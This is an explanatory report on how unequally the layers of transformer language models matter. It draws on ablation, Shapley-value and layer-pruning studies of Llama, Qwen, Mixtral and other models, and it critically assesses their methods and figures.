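# How unequally the layers of a large language model contribute to its tasks: evidence from removing layers and from fine-tuning them

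## What a transformer layer does and how its importance is defined

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes how likely each token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary is to come next. Nearly all such models use the transformer design, in which the text passes through a stack of layers. The layers have the same structure and differ only in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. But some layers matter much more than others. Disabling one layer of a trained model can reduce its answers to guesswork, while disabling another changes almost nothing. Further training also changes the weights of some layers much more than those of others. These differences suggest which layers a developer could remove or leave untrained, and they raise the question of whether particular layers have functions of their own.

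In this report, a layer is a whole transformer block, which has two sublayers, attention and a feed-forward network. Some studies disable the sublayers separately. Layer 0 is the layer nearest the input.

### From text to prediction

Most current language models are decoder-only, so the computation for each token can use earlier tokens but not later ones. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this computation as a series of additions to one vector per token. The model first looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers called its embedding, which has 4,096 entries in Meta's smallest Llama 3 model. The embedding is the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues,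 2021) compares the stream to a communication channel because it does no processing itself, and what one layer adds stays there for all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

Within a layer, attention comes first. Each of its parallel units, called heads, calculates weights over the current token and the earlier ones, forms a weighted sum of information from their vectors, and adds the result to the current token's stream. Only attention moves information between tokens. The feed-forward network then processes each token separately. It expands the token's vector (from 4,096 to 14,336 entries in the smallest Llama 3), applies a non-linear function, shrinks the result back to the original size, and adds it to the stream.

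Modern models also normalise the vector before each sublayer. The standard method subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation; Llama models skip the subtraction and divide by the root mean square. Normalisation changes only the copy that enters the sublayer. The stream itself is not rescaled, so it can contain massive activations, which are extremely large values at a few tokens. After the last layer, an output head converts the stream into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

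According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers, the 70-billion-parameter model has 80, and the 405-billion-parameter model has 126. Based on the paper's dimensions, one layer of the smallest model has about 218 million weights, or 2.7 per cent of the model's total. Four fifths of the layer's weights are in the feed-forward network.

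### Why a model can run without one of its layers

Write h_(l-1) for the residual stream as it enters layer l, and h_l for the stream as it leaves. For layer 0, the entering vector is the embedding. The update is

h_l = h_(l-1) + f_l(h_(l-1))

where f_l stands for everything that the layer adds, from attention and feed-forward network together. To bypass the layer, a researcher drops the second term, which leaves h_l = h_(l-1). The next layer still receives a vector of the right length. That vector contains the embedding and the additions of all earlier layers, and lacks a single term of the sum.

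Ablation means disabling part of a trained model and measuring what is lost, and layers are usually ablated by bypassing them. Bypassing works because the skip connection carries h_(l-1) past the layer unchanged. Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024) bypassed sublayers one at a time in *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, and they point out that without skip connections the removal would probably break the model completely. A network without skip connections computes something like f_3(f_2(f_1(x))). If f_2 is removed, f_3 receives a kind of input that never occurred in its training.

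Bypassing a layer can cause a large loss even though the chain stays intact. The bypass removes one addition from the final sum, but it also changes the input to every later layer, and so changes what those layers add. In a 32-layer model, bypassing layer 0 disturbs the input to 31 other layers, while bypassing layer 31 disturbs only the input to the output head. For this reason alone, one might expect early layers to be harder to do without, though the equation does not determine how much harder, or whether importance should decline smoothly with depth.

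### Scores and training methods

The most direct score for a damaged model is its loss on ordinary text, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

Benchmarks instead count correct answers, in two ways. Likelihood scoring computes the probability the model assigns to each of several given answers, without having it write anything, and counts the question as correct if the right answer is the most probable. In generation scoring, the model writes its answer token by token, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so an early mistake can make everything after it wrong.

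Loss and accuracy need not move together. For ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* fits an S-shaped curve relating the log-likelihood of the correct answers to the share of questions a model gets right. On the flat parts of such a curve, bypassing a layer could make the correct answers noticeably less probable but barely change accuracy.

Fine-tuning takes a model pre-trained on general text and trains it further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a variant that needs fewer computing resources, freezes the original weights and learns a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA learns two thin matrices, B and A, and the model then uses W + BA. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

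Reinforcement learning after pre-training trains the model on its own answers. In the version that *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025) analyses, a checker gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and training makes the rewarded answers more probable. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) explains that GRPO, a widely used algorithm for this, samples a group of answers to one question and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If two out of eight answers are correct, each correct answer ends up with +0.75 and each wrong one with −0.25.

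### Three meanings of importance

Researchers have used these tools to ask three different questions about a layer, often using the word "importance" for all three. Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026) separate two of these questions in *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*

A layer's necessity is how much the trained model depends on it. Researchers measure it by bypassing the layer and recording how much the loss rises or the accuracy falls.

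How much does fine-tuning change the layer? This is plasticity, and the measure is the size of the change in the layer's weights.

*Is One Layer Enough?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines layer contribution as the share of the gain from full reinforcement learning that training a single layer recovers. If a model solves 40 per cent of a set of problems before training, 60 per cent after reinforcement learning on all its layers, and 56 per cent after the same training on layer 15 alone, the contribution of layer 15 is 16/20, or 0.8. The values for different layers need not add up to 1. A single value can even exceed 1, because training one layer sometimes improved the model more than training all of them.

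The three measures can disagree. A layer that performs a step every text requires and no new task alters would have high necessity and low plasticity. Another layer could have high plasticity without any benefit to the model, because plasticity measures only how much the weights change. In practice, different layers do score highest on different measures. Abbes and colleagues tested transformers of up to 14 billion parameters and found that early layers were the most necessary and late layers the most plastic, while Zhang and colleagues found the highest contributions in the middle layers. The choice of measure therefore depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to shrink a model needs to know how necessary each layer is, and high plasticity is no reason to keep one.

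The measures also differ in how much computation they require, which affects how much evidence exists for each. For a 32-layer model, measuring necessity requires 33 evaluations, including one of the intact model, and no training. Measuring the plasticity of every layer requires one fine-tuning run. Measuring layer contribution requires 33 training runs, one for each layer and one for the full model.

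### Early experiments

Researchers were deleting layers from image classifiers before large language models existed. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) took a 110-layer network whose layers formed 54 modules, each with a skip connection, and deleted one module at a time without retraining. Almost every deletion barely changed the error on a standard set of small images. Deleting one of the few modules that reduce the image's resolution raised the error more, but still modestly. In a 15-layer network without skip connections, deleting any layer reduced performance to chance.

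Their explanation was that a residual network amounts to a large collection of paths. Data can go through or around each module, so three modules make eight paths from input to output, and 54 modules make 2^54. Deleting one module leaves half of the paths open. Consistent with this, error rose smoothly as the researchers deleted more modules, and was only about 0.2 with ten deleted. The number of paths explains why the network still works after losing a module, but not why some modules matter more than others, because deleting any one module closes the same number of paths.

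In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) kept every layer but reset the weights of one at a time to their initial random values, then tested the network without retraining it. They called layers that tolerated this "ambient" and layers whose reset ruined the network's performance "critical". In a simple network for recognising handwritten digits, the first layer was critical and the rest were ambient. In residual networks, the critical layers were scattered throughout. A 152-layer residual network had an error of 8.54 per cent on small images, and resetting one module raised it to 8.74 per cent on average, excluding the first module of each stage. On ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, the same procedure raised a 50-layer network's error from 34.74 to 38.54 per cent. How unequal the layers appear therefore depends partly on how much spare capacity the network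 has for its task.

Two other results from the same experiments anticipated later work on language models. In the digit network, how far a layer's weights had moved during training had no obvious relation to how much harm resetting them did. This was an early hint that how much a layer changes in training is separate from how much the network depends on it. Resetting several layers together was also generally harmful even when resetting each one alone was not, although up to about half of these layers could be reset at once if they were chosen carefully.

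In *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models*, Sajjad, Dalvi and colleagues (2020) studied layer removal in three 12-layer language models, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. Developers fine-tuned models of this generation for one task at a time, such as detecting paraphrases or judging sentiment. The researchers removed layers, fine-tuned the smaller model, and tested it on seven tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding. They compared five ways of choosing which layers to remove, and removing the top layers worked best when four or more were removed. The average drop in benchmark score, in points, was as follows.

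| Top layers removed | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 12 | 1.33 | −0.42 (a gain) | 0.54 |
| 4 of 12 | 2.00 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| 6 of 12 | 2.91 | 0.89 | 1.81 |

Removing six layers cut the number of parameters by about 40 per cent and halved the time needed to run the model. Some tasks needed far fewer layers than others. XLNet stayed within one point of its full score with only layers 0 to 2 when identifying duplicate questions from the website Quora, while tasks that involve judging whether one sentence follows from another needed more layers. Removing the two middle layers lowered BERT's score by about one point but lowered XLNet's sharply.

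Sajjad and colleagues tested each model only after fine-tuning, which could have repaired the damage from removing layers, so these figures do not measure whether the removed layers were necessary. For the same reason, their result for the bottom layers is stronger evidence. Removing those layers was the worst of the five strategies in every model, and three passes through the training data did not make up for the loss.

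## What happens when layers are removed

### Removing one layer at a time

To measure how much a model needs each layer, a researcher scores the intact model, then scores it again with only that layer bypassed. The researcher uses the same texts or questions each time and does not retrain the model.

A model that has lost all ability still gets about half of its yes-or-no questions right. If bypassing either of two layers lowers accuracy to 50 per cent, accuracy does not show which layer matters more. Loss has more room to rise, though it also levels off once a model fails completely.

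Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran this experiment on the sublayers of Llama 3 and Mixtral, so Llama 3 8B had 64 units to remove and Llama 3 70B had 160. Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model, has eight alternative networks in place of each feed-forward network, and only some of them process a given token. The six test sets were BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge (science exams), PIQA (physical common sense), WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and OpenBookQA (elementary science).

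Removing any one of a few sublayers near the input usually reduced the Llama models to random guessing. Zhang and colleagues identified three of these "cornerstone layers", as they called them, in each model. Removing any other sublayer did little harm. The table gives the average drop in performance over the six test sets.

| | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornerstone sublayers | attention 0, feed-forward 0 and 1 | attention 0, feed-forward 0 and 3 | attention 0, experts 0, and experts 1 or 3 |
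| Drop after removing one of them | 29.3% | 36.7% | 23.5% |
| Drop after removing one other sublayer | 1.6% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

The entry for Mixtral is uncertain because the last cornerstone is the experts of layer 1 in the study's table but the experts of layer 3 in its text. For the other sublayers, the average drop ranged from 0.4 per cent to 2.8 per cent across combinations of model and test, and was largest for Llama 3 8B on BoolQ.

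The larger Llama model lost more accuracy when a cornerstone was removed, but that is weak evidence that its first sublayers matter more. A larger model usually starts with higher accuracy, so it can lose more before it reaches chance. Mixtral stayed above chance on five of the six tests even without a cornerstone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model which spreads its work over several experts learns to rely less on any one sublayer. That may be so, but Mixtral also differs from Llama 3 in its training, and results from one such model aren't enough to tell whether design or training explains the difference.

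Experiments on whole layers and on newer models had similar results. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) reports that 21 of the 31 layers tested in Llama-2-7B could each be removed with a rise in perplexity of less than 0.5 points. Removing layer 12 caused the smallest rise, 0.22 points, while removing layer 0 or layer 1 was catastrophic. In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) divided the layers of four models from 2024 and 2025 into neighbouring pairs and called a pair critical if removing it alone more than doubled perplexity. They found 3 critical pairs out of 16 in Llama-3.1-8B, 3 of 20 in Qwen3-14B, 4 of 14 in Qwen3-1.7B and 5 of 17 in Gemma-3-4B. The critical pairs were usually the ones nearest the input.

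The early result holds up, with two amendments. By this measure, the critical part of a model is between 15 and 29 per cent of its depth, which is more than a layer or two. The rule about early layers also has exceptions. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that removing some early layers of Qwen models has minimal effect.

### A profile of all 30 layers in a small model

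One recent study seems to contradict this picture. In *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, Wietrzykowski (2026) disabled each layer of SmolLM2-135M in turn. The model has 30 layers and 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many parameters as the smallest Llama 3. The intact model's perplexity on ten English sentences was 22.60. Disabling layer 11 raised it by 63,419 per cent, and disabling layer 17 lowered it by 0.6 per cent. Disabling any one of layers 1, 2, 8, 9, 10, 24, 27 or 28 also more than doubled it. The recorded change for layer 0, which other studies found indispensable, was exactly zero.

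Perplexity is the exponential of loss, so percentage changes in perplexity exaggerate the differences between layers. The changes in loss range from −0.006 to about 6.5, which is still a very large difference between layers of one model.

The zero has a likely explanation in the method, which was not a bypass. Wietrzykowski replaced each layer's weights with the average of the weights of its two neighbours:

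W_l ← (W_(l-1) + W_(l+1)) / 2

Layer 0 and layer 29 have only one neighbour each, so the formula gives no replacement for them, and both have a recorded change of zero. The procedure most probably left them as they were. Another experiment in the same study supports this by showing that neither layer is dispensable. Adding random noise to the weights of layer 0 raised perplexity from 22.60 to 38.6, and doing the same to layer 29 raised it to 1,289.

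The method also makes the other figures hard to compare with those of Zhang and colleagues. A bypassed layer adds nothing to the residual stream, whereas a layer with averaged weights still adds an output, possibly a wrong one. Training doesn't force the units of neighbouring layers to line up, so averaging two working feed-forward networks may not produce a working one. The very large figure for layer 11 therefore combines the loss of that layer's function with the harm done by a faulty substitute.

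Wietrzykowski also set the weights of nine supposedly redundant layers to zero, which amounts to bypassing them, and perplexity rose to 15.5 million. But the nine include layers 0 and 29, so we can infer little about the other seven from this result. Wietrzykowski calls layers 14 and 17 "anti-layers", meaning that the model does better without them. But disabling layer 14 raised perplexity by 5 per cent, and the 0.6 per cent improvement from disabling layer 17 was measured on ten sentences and could easily vanish on ten others. Adding noise to the two layers did lower perplexity further, to 19.4 and 18.5, but on the same ten sentences.

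### Layers that can replace each other

Even a perfect bypass experiment can understate what a layer does. Suppose a model answers 72 per cent of questions correctly. Removing either layer A or layer B alone lowers the score to 70 per cent, but removing both lowers it to 25 per cent, which is chance. Each layer appears to contribute only 2 points when removed alone, although removing both loses 47 points. Anyone who relied on the single removals would wrongly conclude that both layers can safely be removed.

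The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s to divide a group's gains among its members, handles this case by averaging what each layer contributes over the possible orders of adding A and B to the model. A raises accuracy from 25 to 70 if added first, a gain of 45 points, and from 70 to 72 if added second, a gain of 2. Its Shapley value is therefore (45 + 2)/2 = 23.5 points. B has the same value, and the two add up to 47, the total gain from 25 to 72.

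For a model with n layers, let v(S) be its performance when only the layers in the set S are present. The Shapley value of layer i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain layer i, and |S| is the number of layers in S. The second bracket is the gain from adding layer i to that set. The first is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the layers of S come before layer i.

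A Shapley value cannot, however, replace the bypass experiment, because it can be the same for two layers that can replace each other as for two that are both indispensable. Suppose instead that the model in the example needs both layers, so that accuracy is 72 with both and 25 with only one or neither. Adding A first then gains nothing and adding it second gains 47 points, so its Shapley value is again 23.5. Removing one layer at a time distinguishes the two cases, since it lowers accuracy by 2 points when the layers can replace each other and by 47 when both are needed.

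The other difficulty is the amount of computation. A model with 32 layers has 2^32 possible sets of layers, or about 4.3 billion, and each would need its own evaluation. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the number of evaluations as 32 × 2^32 because it counts them separately for every layer. Running that many evaluations is infeasible by either count, so all published values for large models are estimates.

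Zhang and colleagues removed at most four sublayers at a time, and only ones next to each other. They reasoned that a model missing many sublayers gives roughly random answers, so putting one back changes almost nothing, and that distant sublayers affect each other less. By their formula, these two limits reduce the number of samples for the 64 sublayers of Llama 3 8B from 2^64 to 248.

With this method, the three highest-ranked sublayers accounted for 29.1 per cent of the total value in Llama 3 8B, 37.0 per cent in Llama 3 70B and 37.5 per cent in Mixtral. If all sublayers had equal value, three of them would account for 4.7 per cent in Llama 3 8B and 1.9 per cent in Llama 3 70B.

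The shortcuts lose much of what makes a Shapley value useful. Four adjacent sublayers span at most three layers, so the estimate cannot show whether distant layers, such as 10 and 20, can replace each other. The full formula gives each set size the same total weight, and for Llama 3 8B the sampled sizes account for only a sixteenth of the overall weight. Zhang and colleagues accept that leaving out the rest inflates the values but say the ranking stays accurate.

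That is harder to accept than it sounds, because the gains from adding sublayers must add up to the whole difference between chance and full accuracy, whatever order they are added in. If removing four ordinary sublayers barely lowers a model's accuracy, much of the gain must come when the model is between nearly empty and nearly complete, and the sampling leaves out this range. The resulting Shapley values are close to an average of single removals, so their agreement with the bypass results is not strong independent confirmation, and the finding about the first sublayers rests on the bypass results.

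Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning as a Cooperative Game*, sampled more widely. They drew random sets of layers of many sizes, measured the model's perplexity with each set, and trained a small neural network to predict the result for sets they had not tried. They used its predictions to estimate Shapley values, which requires a huge number of results. When they removed nine layers from Llama 3 8B by the resulting ranking, perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, rose to 45. It rose to 64 with SLEB, which removes the layer whose absence does the least harm, tests the remaining layers again, and repeats, and to 2,550 with ShortGPT, which ranks layers by their cosine scores.

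With twelve layers removed, however, SLEB did better on WikiText-2 (127 against 305), although the Shapley ranking still did better on two other text collections. One reason to expect such reversals is that a ranking gives each layer a single number, which cannot capture cases where two layers are safe to remove separately but not together.

Ding and colleagues also give an example in which ranking layers by the effect of removing each one alone fails to identify the best pair to remove. Among single removals, removing layer 27 gave the lowest perplexity (14.98), followed by layer 10 (14.99) and layer 11 (15.02). Among pairs, removing layers 10 and 11 gave the lowest perplexity (15.43), slightly below the 15.45 from removing layers 27 and 10. Measuring again after removing layer 27 did not help, because the best pair does not include that layer. The difference is tiny here, but such differences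 become large when more layers are removed.

### Removing consecutive layers

Developers who want a smaller model need to remove many layers at once. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, tested how far this can go in seven models with between 2.7 and 70 billion parameters. Their idea was that if the residual stream hardly changes between two points in the stack, everything in between can go. To remove n consecutive layers, they compared the stream as it enters each layer l with the stream as it enters layer l + n, using the angular distance

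d = (1/π) arccos(cosine similarity)

at the last token of each text. The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 1 if they point in opposite directions. A cosine similarity of 0.9 gives a distance of about 0.14. They averaged the distance over many texts, found the starting layer with the smallest value, removed the n layers from there on, and connected the two ends.

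Then they healed the model by training it briefly to repair the damage. They used QLoRA, a form of LoRA that stores the frozen original weights in 4 bits each to save memory. The training text was 164 or 328 million tokens of ordinary web pages.

The smallest distances were mostly in the deeper part of each model, but blocks that included the very last layer had some of the largest. The method therefore tended to remove a deep block and keep the final layer. Llama-2-70B could lose up to roughly half of its 80 layers before its accuracy collapsed on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge with four possible answers to each question. The point of collapse differed between families of models:

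| Models | Share of layers removed when MMLU accuracy fell to chance |
|---|---|
| Llama-2 (7B, 13B, 70B) | about 45–55% |
| Mistral-7B | about 35% |
| Phi-2 | about 25% |
| Qwen (7B, 14B) | about 20% |

Healing improved MMLU accuracy only modestly and allowed slightly more layers to be removed before accuracy collapsed. It had a much greater effect on next-token prediction loss. Without healing, the loss rose steeply at about the point where accuracy collapsed, whereas with healing it grew slowly and in proportion to the number of layers removed, even past that point.

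Gromov and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that needs no measurement: keep the last layer and remove the n layers just before it. This worked badly without healing, but with healing it came close to the more careful method on every score. They concluded that healing repairs the mismatch between the layers on either side of the gap and does not teach the model anything new. A healed model's score is therefore poor evidence about which layers were dispensable, since removing two different sets of layers led to nearly equal scores.

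"The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers" interprets its MMLU results as a sign that shallow layers play a critical part in storing knowledge. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that these models don't need their deep layers to answer such questions in multiple-choice form. When the model had to work through grade-school mathematics problems in writing, removing any layers lowered its accuracy.

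### Why the collapse is sudden

Accuracy on MMLU stays nearly flat as layers are removed, then drops to chance within a few more layers. The scoring explains part of this, since accuracy can stay the same while the correct answers become less probable. But it can't explain all of it, because without healing the loss also rose rather abruptly.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, looked for the cause in the layers of the intact model. They applied the model's final normalisation and output head to the residual stream after each layer, which gave the scores the model would assign to the answers if it stopped there. They then subtracted the score of the highest-scoring wrong answer from that of the correct answer and averaged the difference over many questions. They call this average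 the decision margin.

The margin was negative through the early and middle layers, then turned positive quite abruptly, at about layer 18 in Llama 3 8B, 19 in Llama-2-7B and 30 in Qwen3-4B. Before that point, the predictions first favoured one option almost regardless of the question, then spread over all the options.

Shi and colleagues then removed layers one by one, always taking the layer with the lowest cosine score and recalculating the scores after each removal. The first layers removed were beyond the transition, and the models did not collapse. They collapsed when the procedure reached the layers before the transition, after which the margin stayed negative all the way to the output. On ARC-Challenge, Llama 3 8B cut to half its size answered from a state that resembled the intact model's state at only the ninth layer.

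Some of this describes the collapse without explaining it, because a model with a negative margin at the output is by definition usually wrong. The position of the transition in the intact model is more informative, because it predicted how many layers the model could lose, with a correlation of −0.96 across combinations of model and task. There were only three models, though, and the contrast between Qwen3-4B, which had a late transition and collapsed early, and the two Llama models could account for much of the correlation. The older Qwen models also collapsed early in the experiments of Gromov and colleagues, which is consistent with this contrast.

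Fine-tuning after removing layers did not undo the collapse. With 12 of its 32 layers removed, Llama 3 8B recovered some of its margin through fine-tuning, but with 13 or 14 removed, fine-tuning no longer produced a transition. This fits the finding that such fine-tuning moves the point of collapse only slightly.

### Why single-layer effects do not add up

If the costs of single removals added up, choosing layers would be easy: remove the cheapest ones and expect the sum of their costs. The structure of a transformer gives no reason to expect this. Take layer A and layer B directly after it, and let x be the residual stream that enters A. The stream that leaves B is then

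- with both layers: x + f_A(x) + f_B(x + f_A(x))
- without A: x + f_B(x)
- without B: x + f_A(x)
- without both: x

Removing layer B from the intact model takes away f_B(x + f_A(x)). If layer A is already gone, removing B takes away f_B(x), which may be quite different. The two are equal only if B's output does not depend on what A added.

Even if the changes that two removals make to the final residual stream add up exactly, the resulting changes in loss may not, because the softmax and logarithm used to compute the loss are nonlinear.

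Removing more layers from a damaged model can improve it. In *EvoPress*, Sieberling, Kuznedelev and colleagues (2024) compared two versions of Llama 3 8B with sublayers removed. The intact model had a perplexity of 5.54 on WikiText-2, and the first version had a perplexity of 188. The second version was missing the same sublayers as the first and some others, yet its perplexity was 24. It was also better than the first on two collections of web text. Some of the sublayers left in the first version must have been doing harm, presumably because they received inputs unlike those they had received in training. Adding up the damage done by removing each layer alone could not have predicted this, because any further removal that does damage by itself increases the total.

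### Measuring the interactions

Su and colleagues measured the interactions directly by testing every possible combination. This was feasible because they worked with groups of two layers and removed at most six groups, or four in the largest model. The total still came to about 53,000 damaged models. They write c(S) for the rise in loss after removing the set S. For two groups i and j, the interaction is

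μ(i, j) = c({i, j}) − c({i}) − c({j})

A positive value means that removing both layers does more harm than the sum of the harms from removing each one alone. In the example of the two replaceable layers, measured in accuracy instead of loss, the value would be 47 − 2 − 2 = 43 points. For a larger set of layers, the corresponding term is the harm that the smaller sets within it do not already account for.

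Interactions between groups mattered more as more groups were removed. Su and colleagues compared the actual rise in loss with the sum of the rises from removing each group alone. In Qwen3-1.7B, the average gap between the two was 21 per cent of the average actual rise when two groups were removed and 50 per cent when six were. In Llama-3.1-8B, it grew from 7 to 25 per cent. Ranking layers by the effect of removing each one alone is therefore a fair guide to the first few removals, but it becomes increasingly poor as more layers are removed.

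In all four models, the interaction was strongly negative for pairs of critical groups and usually positive for other pairs, most strongly between neighbours. It was negative for critical pairs because losing either group already ruins the model, so losing the other adds little damage. The positive interaction faded over a distance of about 3 layers in Gemma-3-4B and 6 in Llama-3.1-8B, and was close to zero beyond about 10. This gives some support to the assumption of Zhang and colleagues that nearby sublayers interact most, but shows that their limit of four sublayers was too narrow to capture most of the effect.

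Removing a block of consecutive layers raises perplexity a lot because neighbouring layers interact most. The table shows how much higher perplexity is after removing the best possible block than after removing the best possible set of the same number of layers.

| Model | 3 groups removed | 4 groups | 5 groups | 6 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 28% | 77% | 588% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64% | 252% | 512% | 447% |
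| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 34% | 76% | 190% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0% | 18% | not tested | not tested |

When four or more groups were removed, the best set to remove always consisted of two or three separate runs of layers. Choosing the groups that did the least damage when removed alone did not find this set, because those groups tend to lie close together. For four groups, this method gave a perplexity 33 per cent higher than the best set did in Qwen3-1.7B and 581 per cent higher in Gemma-3-4B.

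The apparent conflict with Gromov and colleagues, who removed consecutive layers so successfully, comes partly from how the model is repaired after removal. Su and colleagues repeated all their measurements with a simple repair that needs no training. For each run of removed layers, they fitted a single matrix to approximate the run's effect on the residual stream, and merged it into the weights of the layer before the run. With this repair, the best set of layers to remove became one block, or one block and a short second run. A single matrix can account for the interactions between layers within a run, but separate matrices for scattered runs cannot account for the interactions between those runs.

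Healing by QLoRA is a different procedure, so the comparison is not exact, but it would explain why Gromov and colleagues found that loss rose steeply as layers were removed before healing and gently afterwards. Which layers can be removed with the least harm also depends on the test. The layers whose removal worsens perplexity least are often not the ones whose removal lowers MMLU scores least, and MMLU is the test on which removing consecutive deep layers did so well even without healing.

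Testing all combinations is impossible for deeper models. There are about 10^23 ways to remove 40 of the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B. Jansen, Rausch and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Compression by Block Removal with Constrained Binary Optimization*, therefore estimated the interactions instead. The researchers, most of them at the company Multiverse Computing, multiplied the output of each layer by a factor that is 1 in the intact model and 0 when the layer is gone. They then used gradients on 2,048 text samples to estimate how the loss responds when two of these factors change together. The estimates form a matrix H, and the predicted damage from a removal is proportional to

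Σ_ij H_ij x_i x_j

where x_i is 1 if layer i is removed and 0 if it stays. The terms with i = j represent the costs of single layers and the others represent interactions between pairs. Finding the set with the lowest total is a standard problem in physics and optimisation, and existing search programs find good solutions within seconds.

With 40 layers chosen in this way removed, half its depth, Llama-3.3-70B scored 76.9 per cent on MMLU without any retraining. The intact model scored 82.2 per cent, and a model without the 40 layers with the lowest cosine scores scored 54.0 per cent. With 24 layers or fewer removed, the cosine method was about as good or better, which fits the finding that interactions matter most when many layers are removed. The better of the two half-depth models did much worse on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, where it scored 34.9 per cent against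 66.6 for the intact model.

The predicted damage is also only a rough guide to the real damage, because the mathematics holds for small changes in the factors and removing a layer takes a factor from 1 to 0. When Jansen and colleagues removed 16 of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the set with the lowest predicted damage consisted of layers 14, 16 to 24 and 26 to 31. A second set, with higher predicted damage, consisted of layers 2, 16 and 18 to 31. After a short retraining, the second set did better on all six benchmarks. This result is better evidence that some early layers are dispensable than that scattered removal is generally superior. Jansen and colleagues present it as disproof of the view that the best layers to remove are consecutive, but 14 of the 16 layers in the second set are consecutive, and the cosine method still did better than that set on three of the six benchmarks.

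It is still unclear why neighbouring layers interact. The interactions remained when Su and colleagues replaced each removed group with the average of what it normally adds, which suggests that the cause is not simply that later layers receive a residual stream with the wrong average content. Self-repair, in which later layers restore what a removed group would have added, does not seem to explain the interactions either. It might work when one group is missing and fail when two are, but the amount restored hardly predicted the strength of the interaction.

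The only explanation with any support was that neighbouring layers compute similar things, so one can partly compensate for the loss of the other. Zhang and colleagues had proposed such an overlap in 2024 for all sublayers except the cornerstones. In Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, groups that made more similar additions to the stream interacted more strongly, even after accounting for the distance between them. The relationship was weak in Qwen3-14B and absent in Gemma-3-4B.

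## Scores that estimate importance without removing a layer

Removing eight of 32 layers with SLEB, which retests the remaining layers after each removal, takes 32 + 31 + … + 25 = 228 evaluations. Many developers therefore rank layers by scores that need much less computation. The most popular score compares the residual stream before and after each layer, and one pass of sample text through the intact model is enough to compute it for every layer. Other scores use the size of what a layer adds to the residual stream, or the gradient of the loss. None of these scores directly measures how much the model needs a layer, so their usefulness depends on how well they predict it.

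### The cosine score

The cosine score is one minus the cosine similarity between the stream that enters a layer and the stream that leaves it, averaged over the tokens of the sample text:

score_l = 1 − average of [ h_(l-1) · h_l / ( |h_(l-1)| |h_l| ) ]

The score is 0 if the layer leaves the direction of the stream unchanged, and 1 if the stream's vectors before and after the layer are at right angles. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) called it Block Influence in *ShortGPT*. Like Gromov and colleagues, they assumed that layers that barely change the stream's direction can be removed.

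They scored four models on text from books and removed about a quarter of each model's layers, without retraining. The table gives scores before and after the removal.

| Model | Layers removed | Average of 13 benchmarks | MMLU | XSum (summarising) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 21–29 of 32 | 47.8 → 41.2 | 45.4 → 44.0 | 19.4 → 0.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | 26–35 of 40 | 55.1 → 50.5 | 55.0 → 54.7 | 23.5 → 17.6 |
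| Baichuan2-7B | 22–30 of 32 | 57.7 → 49.1 | 53.9 → 45.8 | 20.8 → 0.04 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 26–35 of 40 | 62.3 → 54.4 | 59.5 → 52.1 | 25.0 → 15.1 |

In each model, the layers with the lowest importance scores formed one unbroken run of deep layers that ended one to four layers before the output. Without these layers, the smaller models kept 85 to 92 per cent of their average benchmark score, a strong result in 2024. That percentage overstates how much ability they kept, because some scores were already at chance. Llama-2-7B scored 33 per cent on a Chinese test with three possible answers, both before and after the removal. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25 per cent, Llama-2-7B kept 93 per cent of its margin over chance and Baichuan2-7B kept 72 per cent.

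### The size of a layer's output

Men and colleagues also tried relative magnitude, the length of the vector a layer adds divided by the length of the stream that leaves the layer. Using it to choose layers worked nearly as well as using the cosine score.

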